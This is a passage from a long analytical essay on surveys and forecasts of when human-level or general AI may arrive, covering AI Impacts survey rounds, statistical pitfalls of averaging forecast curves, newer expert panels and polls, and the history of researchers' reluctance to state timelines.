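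Fitting loses some information, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every possible set of three points. Every gamma curve also climbs to 100% eventually, so none can exactly represent the view of someone like Sutton, who gave AI a 10% chance of never arriving. But Adamczewski tried more flexible curves on the 2023 answers, and they barely changed the combined forecast.

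The last step is to average the curves. For each future year, the organisers add up the chances that all N respondents give to HLMI by that year, and divide by N:

A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The published date is the year in which A(t) reaches 50%. If you repeatedly picked a respondent at random and then picked an arrival date at random from that person's curve, half of the dates would fall before that year. This median can be far from the typical respondent's own median date.

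### One believer among three

Suppose three researchers answer a survey, giving strong AI a 95%, a 45% and a 20% chance of arriving within fifty years. Their average is 53%, so a journalist could truthfully report that researchers, on average, think strong AI more likely than not within fifty years, even though only one of the three thinks so.

The same thing happens with dates. We can give each of the three the simplest gamma curve (k = 1), choosing θ to match their probability at fifty years.

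| | Chance within 50 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 95% | 12 |
| Second respondent | 45% | 58 |
| Third respondent | 20% | 155 |
| Average curve | 53% | 43 |

The average curve reaches 50% after 43 years, although two of the three respondents put their own median dates more than fifty years away. The first respondent is so confident that she outweighs the other two, who are only moderately doubtful.

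An average can also be below 50% when most researchers think strong AI is likely within fifty years. If two researchers put the chance at 60% and a third puts it at 10%, the average is 43%, and someone who saw only that figure would conclude that researchers think it unlikely.

Let A be the average probability that researchers give to strong AI within fifty years, and h the share of researchers who give more than 50%. For a given h, A is highest when everyone in that share gives 100% and everyone else gives exactly 50%. It is lowest when everyone in that share gives barely more than 50% and everyone else gives zero. So h must lie between 2A − 1 and 2A, and can't exceed 100%. If A is 50%, h could be almost anything. Only if A is above 75% must most researchers think strong AI more likely than not within fifty years.

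### Has anyone counted heads?

Some surveys report the median respondent instead of an average curve. Müller and Bostrom took the median of the dates people gave, so their results are a kind of head count. Their overall median of 2040 means that at least half of the people who answered thought HLMI, in the milder sense, was at least as likely as not by then. The median date for 90% confidence was 2075, and fifty years from the survey ended in about 2063, so at least half had not reached 90% within that window. Most of their sample therefore thought HLMI was more likely than not within fifty years, but most did not think it was nearly certain.

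People often describe the AI Impacts dates in the same way. Sarma and colleagues call 2047 "a median estimate of a 50 percent probability", which suggests that the middle respondent gave that year. The mistake is easy to make because 2047 is the median of the average curve.

Grace and colleagues present their results as average curves and don't state what share of respondents put their own median date within fifty years. In the 2016 paper, though, they compared their results with Walsh's and wrote that their experts predicted 2057, four years earlier than the date from the average curve. They called the comparison a difference in medians. If 2057 was the middle respondent's date, at least half of the people in the 2016 survey gave HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 41 years. But they don't explain the figure, and elsewhere in the paper they use "median" for the midpoint of the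 average curve.

The 2023 answers offer better evidence because Adamczewski took the median of the respondents' curves, which is the middle of everyone's chances for each future year. When the median reaches 50%, half of the respondents put the chance at 50% or higher, so it can be used for a head count. He has very low confidence that a median makes a better forecast than an average, but that doesn't affect the count.

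His combined forecast, which gives equal weight to the questions about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), reaches 50% in 2073, exactly fifty years after the survey. If h is the share of the HLMI group who gave at least an even chance within fifty years, and f is the same share of the FAOL group, then the average of h and f is about one half. People asked about occupations gave much later dates, so f is presumably smaller than h, which makes h more than half. If f was 25%, for example, h was about 75%. This argument assumes that he took a single median across both groups, and it doesn't show how large the majority was. Still, most people asked about HLMI in 2023 very likely had a median date within fifty years.

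A third question in the survey gave a similar result. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, and most respondents thought progress was speeding up, which would shorten it. However, image recognition could reach human level decades before a machine can do everything, so these projections are better evidence about the respondents' own areas than about strong AI.

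AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers to the 2023 survey, so analysts don't have to rely on such inferences. Adamczewski's code is also open for anyone to use, according to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. An analyst could fit the curves and count how many pass 50% within fifty years. The survey asked about half of the HLMI group, 875 people, directly for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, so their answers don't need curves.

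### The dates from each round

The table shows when the average curve for HLMI reached 10% and 50% in each round, with the number of years from the survey in brackets. It also includes a separate 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in which 524 of the 2,652 NeurIPS and ICML authors they contacted took part. Their questions were not identical to those of AI Impacts, so the date is only roughly comparable.

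| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2025 (9) | 2061 (45) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Not included | 2060 (41) |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2029 (7) | 2059 or 2060 (37 or 38) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2027 (4) | 2047 (24) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Not reported | 2042 (18) |

The 2022 round has two dates because Grace and colleagues give the date as 2060 but also describe the forecast as 37 years away, which gives 2059. Portfolio, which reported the December 2024 result, uses 2059 for the earlier round. The difference is probably due to rounding, since the survey ran in the summer of 2022 and 37 years and a few months later is around the end of 2059. It doesn't affect any conclusion about the fifty-year claim.

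Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved earlier by only a year or two, so the expected wait shrank mainly because time passed. Over the next two rounds, the date moved about 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 and another five between 2023 and 2024. Portfolio points out that the wait fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years are the time that passed, and the other 19 come from the earlier forecast date.

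This is the opposite of the slippage that Muehlhauser suspected. Someone who habitually put HLMI 45 years away would have moved the date from 2061 to 2069 over the same period.

The 10% dates don't show such a clear trend. They went from 2025 to 2029 and then to 2027, so the date was slightly later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one. Most of the change was in the middle of the curve. Respondents had always given HLMI a small chance of arriving soon, and by 2023 they had moved a good deal of probability from the second half of the century to the first.

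### Could the new venues explain the drop?

The largest drop came in the same year that AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six. If authors at the four new venues expected HLMI much sooner than authors at NeurIPS and ICML did, the date could have fallen without anyone in the original group changing their mind.

About 42% of the people who opened the 2023 survey had published at neither of the original venues. If everyone else still expected HLMI around 2060, this group would have to expect it very roughly thirty years earlier to bring the combined date down by 13 years.

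Grace and colleagues compared the two groups and found that their dates for HLMI differed by about a quarter of a year. The groups also gave similar dates for nearly all the other milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The largest gap was about six years, for FAOL, which is further away and harder to estimate. The new venues therefore explain almost none of the drop in the HLMI date. They can't explain the further drop in December 2024 either, because AI Impacts used the same six venues.

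Grace and colleagues also checked whether the drop between 2022 and 2023 could be due to chance. Among people who had named their own 50% dates, they compared trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. The average wait fell by about 12.5 years, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. This test uses the answers themselves, so the drop isn't a product of the fitted curves either. People asked about fixed years always give later dates, but even that half of the 2023 respondents put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the combined forecast of 2022.

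A little caution is warranted because AI Impacts says it changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, and earlier questions can influence later answers, as the gap between tasks and occupations suggests. But the wording about HLMI stayed nearly the same, and a change of order would need a remarkably large effect to shorten the forecast by 13 years.

The other reason is that forecasts for particular abilities moved much less. Across the 32 tasks in both rounds, the 50% date came forward by only one year on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Most of these tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates could not come forward as far. But the difference suggests that researchers changed their view of the distant goal more than their view of the steps toward it. This pattern could come from a general change of mood after ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched between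 the two rounds, or from a reasonable belief that one kind of system could now learn many tasks that researchers had expected to solve separately.

A similar group of researchers, answering a nearly identical question, gave much earlier dates than before. The surveys don't follow individuals, so this doesn't by itself prove that the same people changed their minds.

### Three readings, four rounds

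To apply the three readings of "may", we need the average chance of HLMI fifty years after each survey. The published dates only tell us when the average reached 10% and 50%, but we can extend the curve with the simplest member of the gamma family:

A(50) ≈ 1 − 2^(−50/m)

where m is the number of years until the average reaches 50%. For the three rounds with a published 10% date, this formula would put that date about 7, 6 and 4 years away. The real figures were 9, 7 and 4, so the fit is decent at the early end. At the late end, the formula probably gives too high a figure, because a real average includes people who expect HLMI in several centuries or never, and they hold the curve down. This matters most for 2023 and 2024, where the formula has to reach furthest beyond the published 50% date.

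| AI Impacts round | Estimated average chance within 50 years | Live possibility (at least 10%) | More likely than not | Nearly certain (at least 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 54% | Yes | Barely, on average; head count unclear | No |
| 2022 | About 60% | Yes | Yes, on average; head count unclear | No |
| 2023 | Up to about 76% | Yes | Yes, and very probably for most respondents | No, on average |
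| December 2024 | Up to about 85% | Yes | Yes, and very probably for most respondents | No, on average |

The first reading easily holds in every round. For the average to be 50%, at least 44% of respondents must give 10% or more. The share would be that low only if those respondents were all certain of HLMI and everyone else answered just under 10%, which is implausible. In 2023, at least half of the people who gave a chance for FAOL within fifty years said 10% or more, and the HLMI group, whom AI Impacts chose at random from the same researchers, was much more optimistic. A clear majority must have given HLMI within fifty years at least a 10% chance.

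It is doubtful whether the 2016 answers meet the "more likely than not" standard. The average forecast reached 50% only five years before the end of the fifty-year window, and asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities shifted the forecast by more than that. The safest description is that the field was about evenly divided, which is enough to make the view mainstream. By 2022 the margin was 12 or 13 years, but converting that into a share of respondents requires the individual answers.

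In 2023 the average curve reached 50% 26 years before the fifty-year limit, and Adamczewski's median supports the view that most individual respondents also thought HLMI more likely than not within that limit. In the December 2024 round, the average reached 50% 32 years before the limit. If it rises to just over 75% by the limit, most respondents must have thought HLMI more likely than not within fifty years, however widely their answers varied. A smaller majority than in 2023 would be surprising, because the 50% date moved five years earlier.

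The average stays below 90% in all four rounds, even with a formula that errs on the high side. So the field as a whole didn't regard HLMI within fifty years as nearly certain, although some of its members did. The December 2024 verdict is the least secure of the four, because with an average of 85%, most people could be above 90% while a sceptical minority lowers the average.

Because HLMI requires more than strong AI does, every "yes" in the table also applies to strong AI. A "no" may not, since researchers who give an 80% chance to a machine that outdoes workers at every task, including plumbing, might give 90% to one that only matches human intellectual ability. Using the FAOL question instead would change the verdicts on the second reading, because the 50% date for FAOL was more than fifty years away in every round.

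### Disagreement is not the same as rejection

A sceptic might reply that an average means little when the answers are so far apart. AI Impacts itself says that individuals "disagreed a lot" about both HLMI and FAOL. If some researchers expect HLMI in ten years and others in two hundred, then 2047 may be hardly anyone's actual forecast, and calling it "what researchers think" is misleading.

The sceptic is right that there is no consensus on the date. Readers can miss this because the published charts show a narrow shaded band around the average curve. In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues produced the band by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample from their own respondents 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the average each time. The band shows how much the average would vary if they had surveyed different people. It was narrower in 2023 because the sample was larger,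 and Grace and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the respondents had come to agree.

But whether disagreement counts against the fifty-year claim depends on what people disagree about. Two fields could each have an average of 55%. In one, every researcher gives strong AI a 55% chance within fifty years, so they all agree that it is slightly more likely than not. In the other, 55% of researchers are certain it will come by then and 45% are certain it won't, so nearly half reject even the weakest reading of the claim. In both fields, at least 55% of researchers think strong AI is more likely than not within fifty years, so that view isn't fringe in either.

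The real answers fall somewhere between these extremes. Researchers can differ widely on how likely strong AI is to arrive within fifty years and still nearly all agree that it may. The three invented respondents, for example, gave probabilities of 95%, 45% and 20%, but all of them accept that it may arrive in that time.

A wide spread also counts against the claim that hardly anyone in the field expects strong AI so soon. If that were true, nearly all of the curves would bunch together at late dates, and the few early ones couldn't raise the average of 1,714 people to 50% within 24 years. Even if one group were completely certain of HLMI by 2047 and everyone else gave it 10%, that group would have to be 44% of the sample to produce a 50% average.

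Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on forecasts for HLMI. If the early dates had come mainly from newcomers or from people whose work is rarely cited, the view could still be marginal in that sense. Each comparison included only slightly more than 200 people and could have missed a modest difference, but the 2016 survey found no such effect either.

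Geography made more difference. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those who had studied in North America. In 2023, they expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else combined. Because the comparison groups differ, these figures don't show that the gap has shrunk by three-quarters. Still, Asia supplied more than a third of the respondents in 2023, so a view that is more common there than elsewhere is hardly fringe.

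The researchers seem to feel less divided than their forecasts are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and only 10% "a lot". The dates they gave range so widely that some of them must disagree with their colleagues more than they realise. Few of those who expect HLMI either soon or late can have thought their own view eccentric.

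## Bringing the last large survey up to date

Researchers answered the newest AI Impacts survey in December 2024. Portfolio points out that their answers were more than eighteen months old when AI Impacts published them. The average forecast date for HLMI had moved five years earlier between the last two rounds, which were only fourteen months apart, so the 2042 date may no longer describe what researchers think.

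The newer evidence comes from a standing panel of experts, a small poll and some individual forecasters, and is too weak to replace a survey of 1,580 published authors. But the December 2024 answers put the 50% date 32 years before the fifty-year limit. Only a very large shift towards later dates would change the conclusion, and a shift that large should be visible even in weak sources.

### A standing panel of experts

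The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that the institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The respondents belong to LEAP, a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, so their median doesn't measure the opinion of machine-learning researchers alone. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

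The panel's definition of AGI requires more than strong AI does. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. It has to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. A machine as good as the average lawyer, accountant and programmer would fail this test, though it might well count as strong AI. A footnote in the institute's article instead describes a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is also more than strong AI requires.

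The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. Panellists therefore had to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology's progress. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, and thinks the others will argue about it for five years, should answer 2040.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

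It would be easy to quote 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI a 50% chance, but that date takes for granted that AGI arrives this century. To remove the assumption, we multiply the two chances:

P(by 2050) ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation works for the other dates.

| By the year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Rough chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
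| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives a 50% chance by about 2057, which is the closest we can get to an ordinary median date. By 2076, fifty years after the survey, the overall chance would be between 60% and 80%. On these figures, the median expert thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive within fifty years, but far from certain.

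The overall figures are rough because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three panellists give AGI an 80%, 95% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' overall chances for 2050 are 16%, 47.5% and 27%, so the true median is 27%.

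The third panellist in this example has unusual views, since he doubts that AGI will come this century but is sure it would come early if it did. The people most confident of AGI probably tend to expect it soonest. If everyone ranks in the same order on both questions, the same person is in the middle on both, and multiplying the medians gives the exact result. So 40% is probably not far off, though only the individual answers could confirm it.

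A date of about 2057 is fifteen years later than the 2042 that AI Impacts got from researchers in December 2024, but the panel's answers over time suggest that opinion has not cooled since then. In the summer of 2025, and again in this survey, the institute asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

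About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down. The question was about impact, not arrival dates. But unlike the AI Impacts surveys, this one followed the same individuals, and their average moved slightly away from scepticism.

The date is more likely later because the panel includes many people outside machine learning and because its definition refers to "every" non-physical occupation. When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date moved from 2042 to 2098. The panel's date falls between those two, roughly where we might expect for a question that mentions occupations but leaves out physical work.

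Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence, so the panel isn't a group of enthusiasts. Across all their questions, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. If the panel consisted of two confident camps, nearly all of the variation would come from disagreement.

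### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Respondents had to have published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints, which may not have been peer-reviewed. About 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. Playtech gives four of the shares for the arrival of AGI, and the others in the table are calculated from those.

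| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| Never | 3.9% | 4 |
| Everything else | 30.1% | 31 |

The first three rows add up to 66%, the share of respondents who thought that AGI was already here or would be by about 2031. The last row presumably contains those who expected it later and those who had no opinion, and some of them must also expect it within fifty years.

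With 103 people, chance alone could move these shares a good deal. The usual margin of error, which should cover the true figure 95 times out of 100, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of people who answered. For a share of 66%, this gives about 9 percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 75%.

That calculation works only if Cybernews picked its respondents at random from the whole field. Playtech doesn't explain how the site found them or how many people it approached. If it wrote to thousands of authors and got 103 replies, or if it just posted a link, people with strong feelings about AGI may have been much more likely to take part. If those who think AGI is here or close were only about twice as likely to answer as everyone else (66 divided by 34), the real share who hold that view would be one half.

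Cybernews's fairly loose definition of AGI also makes it easier to answer with an early date, and its poll came soon after some prominent people had said AGI was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived" in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", but neither man gave a definition or a test.

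Some evidence supported the excitement. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a program has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A researcher who had seen those results could reasonably tell Cybernews that AGI exists and still think that strong AI, which has to match people across the whole range of abilities, does not exist.

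We can set aside the 23 people who gave that answer, since they didn't say when a stricter standard would be met. Of the other 80 people, 45 (56%) expected AGI within five years. The margin of error is about 11 points, so we can't conclude from the poll that most researchers who don't think AGI exists today expect it by 2031.

In Etzioni's 2016 poll, 67.5% of the AAAI Fellows who replied put superintelligence more than 25 years away. In 2026, only 12.7% of Cybernews's respondents did, although Cybernews was also asking about a system well beyond the best human experts. Part of the difference comes from who answered, since the Fellows were a senior and distinguished group and the Cybernews respondents may not have been. But only an extraordinary difference in recruitment could explain all of it.

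#### Breakthroughs in a hurry

Of the Cybernews respondents, 52.4% thought that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% considered current methods sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough, and takes the two majorities to mean that present progress won't be enough.

Some of the people who gave these answers did not expect a long wait. The 52.4% is 54 people, and 68 people said that AGI exists or will exist within five years. There were only 103 respondents, so at least 54 + 68 − 103 = 19 must have given both answers. Presumably nobody thinks that a machine that already exists still requires a breakthrough. If so, at least 19 of the 45 people who expected AGI within five years also expected someone to make a fundamental discovery in that time.

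These respondents may be too optimistic about discoveries, which don't come on schedule. But their answers show that researchers can doubt the current methods and still expect AGI very soon, which was only a logical possibility when the AAAI asked its members about scaling.

#### A Nordic poll about catastrophe

Polls about the danger of AI can sometimes show that respondents expect powerful AI soon, but they usually can't show that respondents don't. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet on how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60% to 80%. They must think that extremely powerful AI is likely by 2050,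 whether or not it meets every condition for strong AI. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, but this doesn't tell us when they expect strong AI, since they may expect it to be safe. A third group thought that nobody knows enough to estimate the risk.

### Forecasts for 2027

The detailed forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. Its members revise their dates every few months, which shows how their opinions changed during 2026.

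The AI Futures Project forecasts particular steps on the way to more powerful AI. One is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

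Then in November they made a much larger change. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

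All of the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

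A superhuman AI researcher isn't quite strong AI, since it could be very good at designing neural networks and poor at practising law. In 2016 the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected their own job to be automated decades after HLMI, but the AI Futures Project expects something close to that to happen first and to speed up everything else.

There are good reasons not to rely on the 2027 date. It depends on an estimate for a single company, which could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and on a guess about how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

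The forecasters also chose this line of work, and people who expect AI to change the world soon have more reason to choose it. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* made the same point about leaders in AI safety. People who think AGI is very far away are less likely to see safety as urgent, so fewer of them become leaders in the field, and a survey of those leaders will give early dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are evidence about how AI is progressing and should be judged by the quality of their reasoning, but they provide hardly any evidence about how many machine-learning researchers agree with them.

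Some readers who follow these forecasts closely thought the November update went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. But he would be surprised if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, again assuming that nobody slows things down. The cautious forecasters in this group therefore differ from the bold ones by only about a year.

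### Researchers who expect another route

Yann LeCun, whom Naam quoted in 2015 as one of the calm researchers, is a prominent critic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI. In March 2025 Fortune presented the AAAI survey's question about scaling as support for his view. Like George, he rejects a method, and that alone doesn't tell us when he expects strong AI.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists some of the reasons for the AAAI panel's doubts: current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't keep learning after training, and lack humanlike structured memory for particular events. They also reason poorly about causes and understand little of the physical world. The panel's 24 researchers worked on their report from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so they were judging earlier systems than those of late 2026.

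A list of missing abilities supports a late date for strong AI only if those abilities are hard to add. Agüera y Arcas also names memory as a gap, but he thinks engineers can probably close it. Someone who agreed with every item on the panel's list would still have to estimate how long it will take to add the missing abilities.

The most direct reply to the 2027 forecasts is Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from inside AI companies. Forecasters have often extrapolated from METR's benchmark, which measures the length of task AI can complete by how long it would take a person. Some of them expect AI to handle tasks worth years of human work by 2027. Naam argues that such tests favour tidy tasks with a clear right answer, because a computer has to mark them. In data from OpenAI and Google on their own everyday work, AI manages far shorter tasks. At OpenAI,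 the length of real task that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in either the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend.

Naam and the AI Futures Project could both be right about their evidence, since they mostly look at different companies. METR's estimate was about Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because that company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. If similar figures from Anthropic also showed slow growth on real work, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

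But the case for strong AI by 2076 would hardly change. Naam calls current systems' abilities impressive and objects to the claim that superintelligence is imminent. Even if AI's progress on real work were five times slower than the forecasters assume, a stage they expect after two years would take only ten.

### From fifty years to five or twenty-five

In late 2026 the public argument is mostly about periods much shorter than the fifty years disputed in the mid-2010s. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five kinds of expert, found that every group had moved its forecasts earlier in recent years. It concluded that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, although many experts disagree and none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

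The next table compares the two most useful groups over five, twenty-five and fifty years from 2026. For AI Impacts, it extends the average curve with the same formula as before, which probably overstates the figure for 2076. The two groups were forecasting different kinds of machine, so small differences between the rows mean nothing.

| | By 2031 | By 2051 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents on HLMI, December 2024 | About 24% | About 65% | Up to about 86% |
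| Median LEAP expert on AGI, spring 2026 | Less than 20% | About 41% | 60% to 80% |

The researchers and the panel both think strong AI is unlikely to arrive within five years, while the AI Futures Project and many of Cybernews's respondents expect something comparable by then. The two groups disagree about whether it is more likely than not to arrive within twenty-five years, but agree that it is within fifty.

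The older dispute over whether AGI will arrive within fifty years hasn't entirely disappeared. The median LEAP expert gives a 20% to 40% chance that AGI, on the panel's strict definition, will take longer than that. A researcher who put that chance at 60% would be in a minority but hardly alone.

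## Why researchers state, change or withhold their estimates

In 2018, eighteen people told Ford the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving. Only Kurzweil and Brooks let him print their names with their answers, and they gave the earliest and latest dates. A reader who saw only those two dates could not have told how the other sixteen were spread between them.

The other sixteen had a date in mind and were willing to share it, so they presumably worried about being identified with it. AI researchers have had reason to worry about this since the 1970s.

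### The AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* lists a cluster of cuts in the 1970s and another around 1990. In 1973 Britain greatly reduced its AI research after the mathematician James Lighthill reported that no part of the field had achieved the major impact its researchers had promised. At about the same time DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, cut its support for academic AI. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. In 1987 the market collapsed for Lisp machines, which were computers designed to run AI programs. A year later the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI.

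The AI winters were not equally severe everywhere. The New York Times reported in October 2005 that commercial and government funding had "evaporated" in the mid-1980s (article copied in pharos, 2005, *Any progress towards AI at all?*, a mailing-list post). In the same article John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, said that AI had continued all along, thanks to researchers' own interest and support from agencies such as DARPA.

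The effect on what researchers said about human-level machines is clearer. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of the field and found that few experts seemed to discuss such machines as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near AI, 59% had expected adult human-level intelligence within fifty years. He knew of no other expert survey on the question until one in 2005. A search for published predictions by individuals found only three made between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power.

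Researchers may have stopped predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon because they no longer believed it, or because they no longer wanted to say it. Some had changed their minds. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory seemed to be growing explosively when he visited in 1974, but that the problems looked harder by the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later.

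Others worried about their reputations. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott described his field as "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In his history of AI, the Stanford researcher Nils Nilsson (2010) recalls that when he proposed work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors would ask exactly what the robot was going to do, and were seldom satisfied with the answer that it was supposed to be general-purpose.

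Nilsson also complained that concern for respectability had a "stultifying effect" on some of his colleagues. He heard them say that AI had made solid progress and shouldn't risk its reputation again, and he thought this caution had pushed them from strong AI towards programs that merely assist human thought. Bostrom, who quotes the complaint in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, says that McCarthy and two other veterans, Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston, felt much the same way.

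These men wanted the field to aim at human-level AI, so they may have mistaken honest disagreement for timidity. But Nilsson's own statements show that a researcher could hold the fifty-year view throughout this period. In the mid-1980s he wrote that many of his fellow AI scientists thought machines were bound to overtake the human mind within fifty years, and possibly within twenty. A reader replied that friends who knew nothing about computers thought these scientists had been watching too much television. In an interview in 2011 or 2012, Nilsson gave machines a 50% chance of doing about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people by 2050.

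### How the goal became respectable again

In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) argued, prematurely, that AI was about to return to its original goal of general, humanlike competence. Ten years later he called another article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", a title that makes sense only if many readers didn't take the idea seriously. In *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, Cohen (2005) remarked that no one in AI claimed to be able to cover the wide range of abilities that the Turing test demands. He was describing what researchers could do at the time, which is compatible with expecting much more by 2055.

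Someone with a reputation from outside the field could be bolder than a young professor applying for tenure, who couldn't count on the same reception. In March 2005 newspapers across the United States reported that Jeff Hawkins had founded a company to achieve human-level AI by applying neuroscience. The company was Numenta, which he co-founded with Dileep George. The computer scientist Peter Kassan, who thought the goal was far off, attributed the coverage to Hawkins's fame as the inventor of the PalmPilot, a handheld computer that had made him rich and respected.

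Researchers who wanted to build strong AI also gained a new name for it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and places to discuss it. The first AGI conference took place in 2008. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the stated aim of solving intelligence, and Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI put AGI into its charter in 2018. By then, researchers could say in job interviews at some of the world's best-paying laboratories that they wanted to build AGI, because those laboratories had announced the same goal.

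This changed what people could say without embarrassment, but it may not have changed what they believed. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, two years before OpenAI's charter, researchers were already about evenly divided on whether HLMI would probably arrive within fifty years. Some of those who thought it would may have held that view for years before anyone asked them.

### Reasons to name an early date

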